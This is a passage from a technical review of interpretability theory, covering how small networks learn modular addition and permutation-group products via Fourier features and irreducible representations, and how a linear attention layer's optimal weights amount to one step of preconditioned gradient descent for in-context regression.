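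He and colleagues describe the combination as majority voting, because each neuron gives a biased score and the biases mostly cancel. For a fixed number of neurons, they found that the gap between the correct answer and the wrong ones was largest when the network used all the frequencies and evenly spread phases.

They justify the use of squares in this analysis with an unusual test. After training the network with ReLU, they swapped in other functions without changing any weights:

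| Function used after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReLU, absolute value | 100% |
| x², x⁴, x⁸ | 100% |
| Exponential | 100% |
| x | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.6% |

Guessing would give 4.3% accuracy. The activation functions that work all have an even part, which takes the same value at x and −x. ReLU is the average of x and |x|, and the x part cancels when the phases are evenly spread, leaving only the |x| part. Swapping the activation function shows that the learned weights don't depend on the exact shape of the ReLU. This is the most direct evidence that a derivation for squared neurons can describe ReLU neurons.

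In the one dissenting report, Mohamadi and colleagues remark in a footnote that gradient descent did not seem, in their experience, to find Gromov's cosine solution. They give no measurements, so it is hard to weigh this against the studies that did find waves. Their penalty on the largest weight may have contributed. For a given largest weight, a square wave contains 27% more of its main frequency than a cosine does, so pure cosines may not be the best solution in their setting.

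### Answers to the four questions

All of these networks add correctly, so the table compares their scores in more detail under "behaviour".

| Network | Behaviour | Form of the neurons | Number of frequencies | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared neurons, separate inputs (Morwani and colleagues) | Margin close to the predicted maximum | Single waves | All | As derived |
| ReLU neurons, inputs added together (He and colleagues) | False peaks at 2a and 2b | Single waves | All | Predicted phase rule, incomplete cancellation |
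| Fully connected, with an embedding or more layers (McCracken and colleagues) | Wrong answers do not tie | Mostly single waves | A handful | Sum of a few frequencies |
| One-layer transformers (Nanda and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues) | Wrong answers do not tie; in the Pizza, the margin also depends on a − b | Mostly single waves | A handful | Clock, Pizza or a mixture |

The single-neuron step of the proof implies that each neuron uses one frequency, and this holds in nearly every network. The step that combines the neurons implies that all frequencies appear, but most networks with architectures other than the theorem's use only some of them. The theorem can therefore be used to predict the form of a new network's neurons with fair confidence, but not how many frequencies the network uses.

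### Multiplication and language models

Whether a network appears to use a few frequencies also depends on the kind of Fourier transform used to analyze it. The weights of transformers that learned to multiply modulo p seemed to contain every frequency at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the weights looked this way because earlier analyses used the wrong kind of transform.

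For a prime p, every nonzero number modulo p is a power of a single number, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 · 6 = 3⁵ = 5. If we list the numbers in order of their exponents, multiplication becomes addition modulo p − 1. With this ordering, the embedding of a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 contains only a few frequencies, and its neurons fall into clean groups by frequency. Evaluating Gromov's cosine weights at the exponents also gives the construction for products that he lacked, at least for nonzero numbers.

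Fourier features also appear in language models, which learn arithmetic from text. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied ordinary addition, where the answer does not wrap around. They found that the model uses low frequencies to estimate the size of the answer and high frequencies to determine details such as whether it is even or odd. Models they trained on addition from scratch used only the low frequencies and were less accurate, but starting from a pretrained model's embeddings fixed this.

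Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Intervening on this representation changed the models' answers, and they propose that the models add using a version of the Clock algorithm.

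These periods fit the decimal system, whereas the frequencies in a network trained modulo 113 vary from run to run. The theorem doesn't predict these periods, because it assumes that all inputs are equally common and that numbers have no written form, and neither is true of text. The language models therefore show that periodic representations of numbers arise well outside the small networks the theory covers, but not that they arise because they maximize a margin.

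## Group operations: representations, cosets and what the optimum leaves open

Addition modulo p is an example of a group operation. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every other unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. As in modular addition, the network receives two elements a and b as one-hot vectors and must output their product ab.

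Morwani and colleagues proved a version of their margin theorem for many groups. Three other teams analyzed ordinary ReLU networks that had learned one of these groups. They largely agree about what individual neurons do but disagree about how the neurons together compute the group product.

### Permutations as matrices

S₃ is the group of the six ways to rearrange three objects. S₄ has 24 elements and S₅ has 120. The product ab means applying b, then a. The order matters. If a swaps 1 and 2, and b swaps 2 and 3, then ab sends 1 to 2 but ba sends 1 to 3.

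A representation assigns each group element a matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For S₃ we can use the 3×3 matrices that permute a vector's coordinates. These all leave the vector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so the representation splits into two parts, one acting on the line through that vector and one on the plane perpendicular to it. The three coordinate axes, projected onto that plane, point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. The six permutations act on the plane as the triangle's symmetries: the identity, two rotations by 120 degrees and three reflections.

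The resulting 2×2 matrices can't be split any further, so they form an irreducible representation, or irrep, called the standard irrep. S₃ has two other irreps, both made of 1×1 matrices. The trivial irrep assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign irrep assigns +1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

For addition modulo p, the nontrivial irreps are the frequencies of the earlier sections. Frequency k turns the number a into a rotation by the angle 2πka/p, whose matrix entries are the cosine and sine waves. Similarly, each matrix entry of an irrep gives a list with one number per group element. For S₃, S₄ and S₅, every weight list can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of these lists. An irrep of dimension d gives d² lists. S₅ has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the squares of these dimensions add up to 120, the number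 of elements in S₅.

The character of an element is the sum of the diagonal entries of its matrix. Elements that rearrange in the same way, such as the three swaps in S₃, form a conjugacy class and share the same character:

| Irrep of S₃ | Identity | Each swap | Each rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A character takes its maximum value at the identity, so the character of abc⁻¹ is at its maximum when c = ab, just as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) is at its maximum when c ≡ a + b (mod p). For the sign irrep, half of all values of c reach the maximum, so this irrep alone can only narrow the answer to half the group.

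Cosets are another way to organise the same group. In S₄, the six permutations that leave object 4 in place form a subgroup, because combining any two of them also leaves 4 in place. Its left cosets divide the 24 permutations into four sets of six by where they send object 4, and its right cosets do so by which object they send to position 4.

### The theorem and its condition on characters

The theorem covers groups whose irreps can all be written with real numbers, which includes S₃, S₄ and S₅. The squared network, the L2,3 norm and the full dataset are the same as for modular addition. Let d run over the dimensions of the nontrivial irreps, and let |G| be the number of elements. If the network has at least 2 · (sum of d³) neurons and the characters meet a condition explained below, the maximum margin is

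γ* = 2 / (3 · √(3|G|) · sum of d^2.5)

In any network that reaches the optimum, each neuron with nonzero weights uses a single nontrivial irreducible representation (irrep), meaning that its weights u, v and w are all combinations of that irrep's matrix entries. Every nontrivial irrep appears in at least one neuron.

For S₅ the required width is 2 · (1 + 64 + 64 + 125 + 125 + 216) = 1,190 neurons, and the margin is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The width is this large because the network multiplies matrices one entry at a time. For an irrep of dimension d, the character of abc⁻¹ is a sum of d³ products, each with one matrix entry for a, one for b and one for c. Two squared neurons can compute one such product, so the sign irrep takes 2 neurons and the six-dimensional irrep takes 432.

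The proof follows the one for modular addition, with one new difficulty. If all wrong answers have equal weight, the best neuron for an irrep of dimension d has an average margin proportional to 1/√d. Sign neurons would then have a larger average margin than all the others, but a network of sign neurons can't distinguish two permutations of the same sign. The certificate must therefore weight the wrong answers unequally, so that the best neuron for each irrep has the same average margin. For S₃, the three wrong answers that differ from the correct one by a swap each get a weight of 0.15, and the two that differ by a rotation each get 0.27.

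These weights can't be negative, and this is where the condition on characters comes from:

sum of d^1.5 · (character of C) < 0, for every conjugacy class C except the identity

In S₃, the sum is −1 for the swaps and 1 − 2.83 = −1.83 for the rotations. S₅ only just meets the condition, because the sum is −0.30 for permutations that cycle all five objects. S₆ fails it, because the sum is +11 for permutations that cycle five of the six objects.

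For groups that fail it, Morwani and colleagues show that every neuron in an optimal network still uses a single irrep, but only some of the irreps appear, and only some of the wrong answers tie for the highest wrong score. The prediction that each neuron uses a single irrep therefore covers more groups than the prediction that every irrep appears.

The test of the theorem on S₅ used a network of 2,000 neurons with squared activations, trained for 75,000 steps with a small L2,3 penalty. The margin approached the predicted maximum. Each neuron began as a random mixture of irreps and ended with only one, and larger irreps had more neurons, as in the construction. Smaller networks for S₃ and S₄ behaved the same way. As in the earlier tests, though, the activation and the penalty were the ones the proof assumes.

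### Multiplying matrices or checking cosets

The networks at the centre of the dispute have 128 ReLU neurons, ordinary weight decay and a training set of 40% of the pairs in S₅. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that such a network works in three steps:

1. The input weights turn a and b into the matrices R(a) and R(b) of some irrep.
2. The ReLU neurons multiply the matrices to get R(ab).
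3. The output weights compute the character of abc⁻¹ for every answer c.

In their main network, 7 neurons used the sign irrep, 119 used the standard irrep and 2 were always off. The characters of these two irreps explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores cut the loss by 70%. Removing the standard irrep's R(ab) from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that depended on a or b alone did not change the loss.

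The second step is the weak point. The entries of R(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variation in the standard neurons. Chughtai and colleagues worked out the multiplication in detail only for the sign irrep, where it means checking whether two signs agree. For the 4×4 matrices of the standard irrep, they could recover the product from the activations but did not explain how the neurons computed it.

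Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks with the same design and reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They noticed that a neuron's input weights took only a few distinct values, and that permutations in the same coset shared a value. In more than 99% of the neurons, the weights varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and the variation within cosets was usually close to zero.

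Suppose a neuron checks whether the product ab sends 1 to 5. This happens exactly when b sends 1 to the position that a then sends to 5. The neuron assigns the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five positions. It takes the number for the position that a sends to 5 and subtracts the number for the position that b sends 1 to. The result is zero if the two positions are the same. Otherwise, ab does not send 1 to 5, and the neuron lowers the scores of all answers that do. Because ReLU turns negative results into zero, the network also needs a neuron with the opposite signs. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and checking all of them is enough to identify any permutation in S₅.

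Stander and colleagues looked for the matrices R(a) and R(b) in the weights and found them only for the sign irrep. They also argued that coset checks explain why the scores look like characters. In the standard irrep, the character of abc⁻¹ equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces the same scores as one that multiplies matrices, so we can't determine from the scores alone which method a network uses.

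A list that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup usually mixes several irreps, but each trained neuron used only one. Stander and colleagues' coset interpretation does not explain this, and they guessed that margin maximization was responsible. The theorem shows that margin maximization can cause this in squared neurons.

### Causal tests that fit both accounts

Stander and colleagues tested their account by altering the trained networks, and all four of their predictions held. They expected swapping the input weights for a and b to destroy performance, because the two use different kinds of coset. Reversing the sign of one set of weights should also destroy it, since matching positions would no longer cancel, but reversing both should be harmless. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve performance, because one neuron could then do the work of two.

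Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated these tests on networks for addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the group has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so its networks cannot use exact cosets (the approximate cosets of McCracken and colleagues are a looser notion). The results were nearly the same:

| Change to the trained network | Accuracy on S₅ (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
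|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for a and b | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last result has a simple explanation that doesn't involve cosets. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and as in the modular addition network of He and colleagues, the x/2 terms cancel in the sum over the neurons, leaving only |x|/2. Switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that is already accurate. The coset account could have failed these tests, but passing them is weak evidence for it.

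### A finite set of vectors

Wu and colleagues found a structure in the S₅ networks that both earlier teams had missed. In the plane of the standard irrep of S₃, every permutation moves the corners of the triangle onto one another. The standard irrep of S₅ has a similar set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the trained weights contain these vectors. If p and r are two vectors from the set (possibly the same one) and q is some other fixed direction, a neuron's weights are, up to scale,

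u(a) = p · R(a)q, v(b) = −q · R(b)r, w(c) = −p · R(c)r

A full circuit has one neuron for each of the 25 choices of p and r, and all 25 neurons share the same q. The five numbers in the coset account are the dot products of q with the five vectors. So the weights come from a single irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any list with both properties must have this form.

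Their formula also shows how the neurons work together, which neither of the earlier accounts fully explained. For each object, the circuit compares the position to which b sends it with the position from which a would have to move it to match the proposed answer c. The two positions are the same for all five objects if c is correct, but differ for some objects if c is wrong. The circuit subtracts a penalty from c's score whenever the second position has the larger number. The differences between the two positions' numbers add up to zero over the five objects, so a wrong answer always incurs at least one penalty, provided the five numbers are distinct. With the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, wrong answers score between 2 and 12 units below the correct one.

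The penalties depend only on the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so a network that follows the formula exactly has the same margin on every question.

### Turning an explanation into a proof of accuracy

Wu and colleagues used this symmetry to test the explanations in a stricter way. They wrote a program that receives a trained network and an explanation of it, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It works as follows:

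1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the idealized network's margin.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can stray from the idealized ones.
4. Count the questions on which the margin exceeds that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

A wrong explanation can't inflate the result, because it makes the idealized network either inaccurate or very different from the real one. Running the network on all 14,400 questions instead would give the exact accuracy but require no understanding. A good explanation should give nearly the same result with less computation.

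For S₅, checking every question took 2.20 seconds on average, while using the new explanation took 0.75 seconds because a single question is enough to find the idealized network's margin. With the new explanation, 45 of the 100 networks received a guarantee of at least 95%, whereas with the coset explanation all 100 received a guarantee of 0%. The coset explanation specifies which permutations share a weight but not the values of the weights, so the program has to assume unfavourable ones. Wu and colleagues report that they could not obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

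A guarantee of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, because an unnecessarily crude calculation can produce one. The timing also makes the method look somewhat faster than it is, since it leaves out the work of finding the vectors in each network. A high guarantee is still much stronger evidence than the causal tests provide, because it covers every input and an explanation that is merely consistent with the data would not produce one.

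Most of the guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 of them departed from the formula in at least one of two ways. In some, q varied from neuron to neuron, which breaks the symmetry between questions. These networks had higher loss and larger weights than the others, so they had probably settled in a poor local minimum. This fits the margin theory, since a maximum-margin network for S₅ must have the same margin on every question, and using the same q in every neuron is one way to achieve that.

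Other networks lacked some of the pairs of p and r. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as a layer for modular addition approximates an integral. One or both defects appeared in 48% of the networks they trained on S₄ and 78% of those trained on A₅, the group of 60 even permutations in S₅.

### What carries over from squares to ReLU

All 100 S₅ networks, including those that Wu and colleagues could not explain, had neurons with a single irrep and weights that were nearly constant on cosets. The derivation predicts the single irrep, but this property doesn't determine how the neurons compute the product together.

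The maximization behind the theorem in fact fixes more about each neuron than the theorem states. For a squared neuron that uses the irrep R, the average margin is largest when the weights have the form

u(a) = p · R(a)q, v(b) = q · R(b)r, w(c) = p · R(c)r

for some vectors p, q and r. This is the group version of the phase rule for modular addition. Apart from a minus sign that r can absorb, it is also the form that Wu and colleagues found in ReLU neurons. They report it for every group they examined whose irreps are real, even where they couldn't explain how the neurons interact. So at the level of one neuron, the derivation for squares describes ReLU networks in considerable detail.

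The optimal squared network and the ReLU circuit differ in how their neurons combine. In the optimal squared network for S₅, all wrong answers get the same score, which requires the vectors q of each irrep's neurons to be spread evenly over all directions. The ReLU circuit uses a single q, and its wrong answers don't all get the same score. The theorem doesn't cover ReLU neurons, so it doesn't show whether the circuit is optimal for them.

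The choice of irreps differs as well. The optimal squared network uses all six nontrivial irreps of S₅. In 50 ReLU networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained, the most common outcome was two, typically the sign and standard irreps, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. This isn't a fair test of the theorem, because the networks were too small. A full ReLU circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in its set, and the sets differ in size:

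| Irrep of S₅ | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons in a full ReLU circuit | Neurons in the squared construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (dimension 4) | 5 | 25 | 128 |
| Standard times sign (dimension 4) | 10 | 100 | 128 |
| First of dimension 5 | 6 | 36 | 250 |
| Second of dimension 5 | 10 | 100 | 250 |
| Dimension 6 | 20 | 400 | 432 |

A network with 128 neurons is too small for the full six-dimensional circuit, let alone for all the circuits at once. Chughtai and colleagues also tried widths of up to 256 and saw no clear effect on which irreps the networks learned, but 256 neurons are still too few for the largest circuit.

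The set sizes also help to explain a result that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned the standard irrep much more often than its product with the sign irrep, although both have dimension 4. The squared theorem does not distinguish between the two, because its margin depends only on the dimensions, but with ReLU the second takes four times as many neurons. Chughtai and colleagues note that the second irrep would give better performance for the same weight norm. If so, these networks usually learn the circuit that needs fewer neurons rather than the one that performs better for its weight norm.

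## Deriving one step of gradient descent for in-context regression

A derivation for in-context regression minimizes the expected squared error, because there is no margin to maximize. In 2023, three teams derived the optimal weights for a transformer with one linear attention layer. They found that the optimal layer makes the same predictions as one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and their formulas give the step size.

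As before, each prompt has its own hidden vector w and contains n examples with yᵢ = w · xᵢ, followed by a new input x. Each input has d entries.

### A gradient step as an attention layer

Suppose we estimate w from the examples by gradient descent. We start with the guess v = 0 and measure its error by half the average of (v · xᵢ − yᵢ)². The gradient at v is the average of (v · xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which at v = 0 is just minus the average of yᵢxᵢ. One step of size η therefore moves the guess to η times the average of yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new input is

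prediction = (η/n) · sum over i of yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

A linear attention layer can compute this exactly. It multiplies each input item by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then adds up the values, weighting each by the dot product of its key with one item's query.

Von Oswald and colleagues represent each example as one item (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the new input as (x, 0). The query and key matrices keep only the x part, so the dot product of the new input's query and an example's key is xᵢ · x. The value matrix keeps only yᵢ and reverses its sign, and an output matrix multiplies the result by η/n. The layer adds this to the 0 in the new input's item, and reversing the sign again gives the prediction.

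For example, let d = 1 and w = 3, so the right answer for x = 2 is 6. From the examples (1, 3) and (−2, −6), the formula predicts 15η, which is right if η = 0.4. From the examples (1, 3) and (−1, −3), it predicts 6η, which is right if η = 1. The layer uses the same weights, and so the same η, for every prompt. Its predictions are therefore wrong on most prompts, even though a single example is enough to work out w.

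### Trained layers compared with the construction

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer to see whether it would learn these weights. Each prompt had 10 examples in 10 dimensions, and the entries of x were uniformly random between −1 and 1. They trained the layer with Adam, using new prompts at every step. For comparison, they built a second layer from the construction and chose its step size by a search over 10,000 prompts.

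They then ran both layers on 10,000 test prompts. Each layer's prediction is linear in the new input, so on each prompt the layer effectively uses some weight vector in place of w. They measured how far apart the two layers' predictions and effective weight vectors were, and how closely the vectors' directions matched. By the end of training, the two layers had the same loss and their vectors were almost perfectly aligned.

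This agreement is informative because one gradient step is inaccurate here. Even with the best step size for these prompts, about 1.5, its expected squared error is about half that of always answering 0. Two accurate methods would agree simply because both were close to the right answer, but the trained layer makes the same large errors as the gradient step.

The trained and constructed weights also agreed after rescaling, and a layer that used their average had the same loss as a layer that used either set. When von Oswald and colleagues widened the range of inputs beyond the training range, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together.

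In another test, the researchers applied each layer many times in a row, instead of once as in training. Both layers diverged quickly, but when the researchers scaled every update down to 75% of its size, both lowered the loss steadily over 50 repetitions.

### The best step size in one dimension

These experiments show which weights training finds but not why it finds them. For d = 1, we can derive the best step size in a few lines. We assume that w and all the inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the y values contain no noise.

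Since yᵢ = wxᵢ, the prediction is ηs · wx, where s is the average of the squared inputs xᵢ². The right answer is wx, so the error is (ηs − 1)wx. Both w and x are independent of s and have an average square of 1, so the expected squared error is

average of (ηs − 1)² = η² · (average of s²) − 2η · (average of s) + 1

The average of s is 1. To find the average of s², write it as a sum of n² products xᵢ²xⱼ², divided by n². The n products with i = j are fourth powers, which average 3 for a normal distribution, and the other n(n − 1) products average 1. The average of s² is therefore (3n + n(n − 1))/n², or (n + 2)/n. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives

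η = n/(n + 2)

With 10 examples, the best step size is 0.833, and its expected squared error is 2/(n + 2), or 0.167. A step size of 1 would give the right answer on average, since s averages 1, but its expected squared error is 2/n, or 0.2. With one example, a step size of 1 has an expected squared error of 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering 0. The best step size is then ⅓, with an error of 0.67.

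The best step size is less than 1 because overshooting can cause a larger error than undershooting. The factor (ηs − 1)² is at most 1 when s is small and the prediction is too close to 0, but it has no upper limit when s is large and the prediction overshoots.

Least squares avoids the problem by dividing the sum of xᵢyᵢ by the sum of xᵢ², which varies between prompts and averages n. The layer must divide by a constant, and the best constant is n + 2.

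### More dimensions and unequal variances

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, solved the problem for any number of dimensions. They assume normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix Σ, a hidden vector with variance 1 in every direction, and no noise. If the inputs also have variance 1 in every direction, the best step size is

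η = n/(n + d + 1)

The step gets shorter as d grows because each entry of w adds noise to the estimates of the others. For example, the layer estimates the first entry of w by averaging yᵢ times the first entry of xᵢ, but yᵢ also depends on the remaining d − 1 entries of w. Their contributions would cancel over very many examples, but with only n, some noise remains, and a shorter step reduces its effect.

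With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, as in the main experiments of Garg and colleagues, the best step size is 0.66. The expected squared error is then still 34% of the error from always predicting 0, while least squares makes no error.

If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, no single step size works well. The average of yᵢxᵢ is then close to Σw instead of w, so the component of w in each direction is multiplied by the variance in that direction. If the variances are 4 and 1, a step of ¼ is about right for the first component but recovers only about a quarter of the second, while a step of 1 makes the first component about four times too large.

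The optimal layer uses a different step size for each direction, which makes it a step of preconditioned gradient descent. In a direction with variance λ, the step size is

1 / ((n + 1)λ/n + tr(Σ)/n)

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances in all directions. For variances 4 and 1, the formula gives:

| Variance | Inverse of the variance | Step size, n = 10 | Step size, n = 1,000 | Average share of w recovered, n = 10 |
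|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.249 | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.994 | 63% |

As the number of examples grows, the step size approaches the inverse of the variance, which exactly undoes the distortion. With 10 examples, the layer shrinks its estimate in both directions, but more in the low-variance one. That direction accounts for only a fifth of the variation in y, so the noise from the other direction is relatively large. Ahn and colleagues liken the trace term to a regularizer, a penalty that keeps estimates small when data are scarce.

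The loss is not convex in the layer's weights, because the prediction multiplies one weight matrix by another. Ahn and colleagues get around this by treating the products of weights as free variables. The loss then splits into one convex problem for each direction. As with the certificates for classification, they only need to check a proposed solution, here by showing that the gradient is zero. A single layer can produce all of these solutions at once, so together they are also optimal for the layer.

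### Why the layer can't do better than one step

The proof by Mahankali and colleagues gives more insight into where the gradient step comes from. They add random noise with variance σ² to every y, and assume that w and the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. The best possible predictor is then ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the length of the estimated vector. Its estimate is

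ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs x₁ to xₙ, and y is the list of outputs.

Mahankali and colleagues first show that the layer's expected loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and ŵ, the ridge regression solution. Lowering the loss therefore means getting closer to ŵ. The layer can't match ŵ exactly, because it can't invert a matrix and can only combine sums of the products xᵢxᵢᵀ, yᵢxᵢ and yᵢ². They then use two symmetries of the data to find the closest match.

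Reversing the signs of w and the noise gives an equally likely prompt in which every y has the opposite sign. Both ŵ and the sum of yᵢxᵢ also change sign, but the sums of xᵢxᵢᵀ and yᵢ² stay the same, so including them in the estimate can only add error on average.

That leaves the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which the layer could multiply by any matrix. But rotating all the inputs also gives an equally likely prompt, so the best matrix must act the same in every direction. It therefore multiplies the sum by a single number, which is the step size. The difference between ŵ and this gradient step is uncorrelated with everything else the layer can compute, so no other weights bring the layer closer to ridge regression.

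Mahankali and colleagues write the step size as a ratio of two averages. In the notation used here, this ratio simplifies to n/(n + d + 1 + σ²), so noise shortens the step further. In one dimension, ridge regression divides the sum of xᵢyᵢ by the sum of xᵢ² plus σ², while the best layer divides the same sum of xᵢyᵢ by n + 2 + σ².

For inputs with unequal variances, they assume that the hidden vector has covariance Σ⁻¹, so every direction contributes equally to y. Rescaling the inputs then turns the problem into the equal-variance one, and the best preconditioner is Σ⁻¹ times a single scalar. For variances 4 and 1, 10 examples and no noise, the step sizes in the two directions are 0.192 and 0.769, both 77% of the inverse variance. Under the assumptions of Ahn and colleagues, the layer instead shrinks the two directions by different amounts. The predicted weights therefore depend on the distribution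 of the hidden vectors as well as that of the inputs.

### Targets that are not linear

The symmetry argument hardly depends on y being a linear function of x. Mahankali and colleagues extend it to prompts in which y = f(x) plus noise, where f is a random function that changes from prompt to prompt. The inputs must have variance 1 in every direction, and the distribution of f must stay the same if we rotate the inputs or replace f with −f. A neural network of any depth meets both conditions on f if the weights in its first and last layers are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The optimal layer still takes one gradient step for linear regression, though the step size may change.

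The theorem doesn't show that a gradient step is a good method for all the targets it covers. For example, suppose f(x) is the squared length of x in half of the prompts and minus the squared length in the other half. This meets the theorem's conditions, and a few examples are enough to tell which function a prompt uses. But the layer's output is linear in the new input whatever the layer's weights are, and no linear function predicts these targets better than 0 does, so the optimal step size is 0.

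### Whether training reaches the optimum

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow can find the best weights. They made the same assumptions about the data as Ahn and colleagues and got the same preconditioner. Their layer merges the key and query matrices into one, and the value and output matrices into another. The loss is an average over infinitely many prompts.

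The theorem requires every weight to start at zero, except for the entry that multiplies the y values and the block that compares one x with another. The entry starts at a small positive number r. The block starts at r times a matrix of norm 1, which may be random but must be positive semidefinite, meaning that it never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees. The theorem also sets an upper limit on r, which is about 0.54 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions with variance 1.

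The one-dimensional case shows why the starting point matters. The layer then has two weights, a and b, and the step size is their product. Gradient flow changes them at the rates

da/dt = b · (1 − ab(n + 2)/n) and db/dt = a · (1 − ab(n + 2)/n)

If a and b start at the same small positive value, they stay equal and grow until ab reaches its optimum, n/(n + 2). If they start at exactly opposite values, they both shrink to zero, and the layer then always outputs 0. This end point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but some nearby weights have a lower loss. In one dimension, the weights reach it only from exactly opposite starting values.

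For the general case, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that under their starting conditions, the gradient stays large relative to the remaining excess loss, so training can't stall before it reaches the minimum. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) uses this result to study the training of softmax attention on long prompts.

The theorem doesn't cover standard initialization, which gives all the weights small random values. The layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained with Adam suggest that the special starting point isn't necessary in practice. But their inputs had the same variance in every direction, so their comparison doesn't test the predicted preconditioner.

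### Prompts unlike those in training

The formula also predicts how the layer will behave on unfamiliar prompts. The layer uses only the average of yᵢxᵢ from the examples. Its weights fix the preconditioner, which depends on the length of the training prompts and the variances of their inputs.

A layer trained on short prompts therefore can't make full use of long ones. In one dimension, a layer trained with 10 examples per prompt always uses a step size of 0.833, so its predictions are 17% too small even if a new prompt has unlimited examples. In general, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that the excess error is at most of order 1/M + 1/N², where M is the number of examples in the new prompt and N the number in the training prompts.

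Changes to the task do much less harm. If the prompts are long enough, the layer predicts well for any hidden vector, including one much longer than those in training. If the y values are noisy or nonlinear, its error is close to that of the best linear predictor. The layer also works when the new input comes from a different distribution than the examples.

Changing the scale of all the inputs does cause errors. Doubling them from their training scale quadruples their variance, which the preconditioner no longer cancels, so the predictions are four times too large. Least squares would be unaffected, so Zhang, Frei and Bartlett conclude that the layer does not implement it, even where its predictions look similar. The errors also fit an earlier experiment by von Oswald and colleagues, in which the losses of the trained layer and the gradient step rose quickly outside the training range.

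Training on inputs of many different scales does not fix this for a single layer. Suppose the variance λ in each direction changes from prompt to prompt and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The layer can store only one step size per direction, and for long prompts the best choice is the average of λ² divided by the average of λ³, which is 2/6 = 1/3. With this step size, predictions are the right size for directions with variance 3, but only a third of the right size for directions with variance 1. Gradient flow still reaches the best weights from a suitable starting point, so the failure comes from the architecture, not from training.

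### An algorithm or a formula

The computation in the optimal layer can be described in other ways besides gradient descent. When the variances are equal, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) equates the formula with linear kernel regression. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that it is also a form of kernel smoothing, which weights each known y by the similarity between its x and the new input. Xu and Fang (2026), in *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, describe attention over a long prompt as reading off how the inputs and outputs vary together, and show that this amounts to one gradient step.

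We can't use a single layer's predictions to choose between these descriptions, because they all give the same numbers. Gradient descent is distinctive as an algorithm because it repeatedly measures the error of its current guess and corrects the guess. A single step from 0 has no earlier guess to correct. The errors are just the y values with their signs reversed, and the gradient is an average of products that one could compute without considering errors.

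The name "gradient descent" becomes more informative when the layer runs several times. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the layer updates the examples along with the new input, subtracting from each yᵢ the amount that the gradient step predicts for it. The second pass therefore works on the remaining errors, as a second step of gradient descent would. This explains why their trained layer kept lowering the loss when they applied it repeatedly. Once its weights match the construction, each further pass must act as another gradient step.

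However, repeating the layer would carry out gradient descent under only one of two sign conventions, although both give the same prediction in a single pass. Von Oswald and colleagues reverse the sign of the layer's output to get the prediction, as do Ahn and colleagues, but Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use the output as it is. Their optimal layer therefore adds its predictions to the examples' y values instead of subtracting them. With long prompts, the first pass would roughly double the y values, and a second pass would bring the prediction to about three times the right answer.

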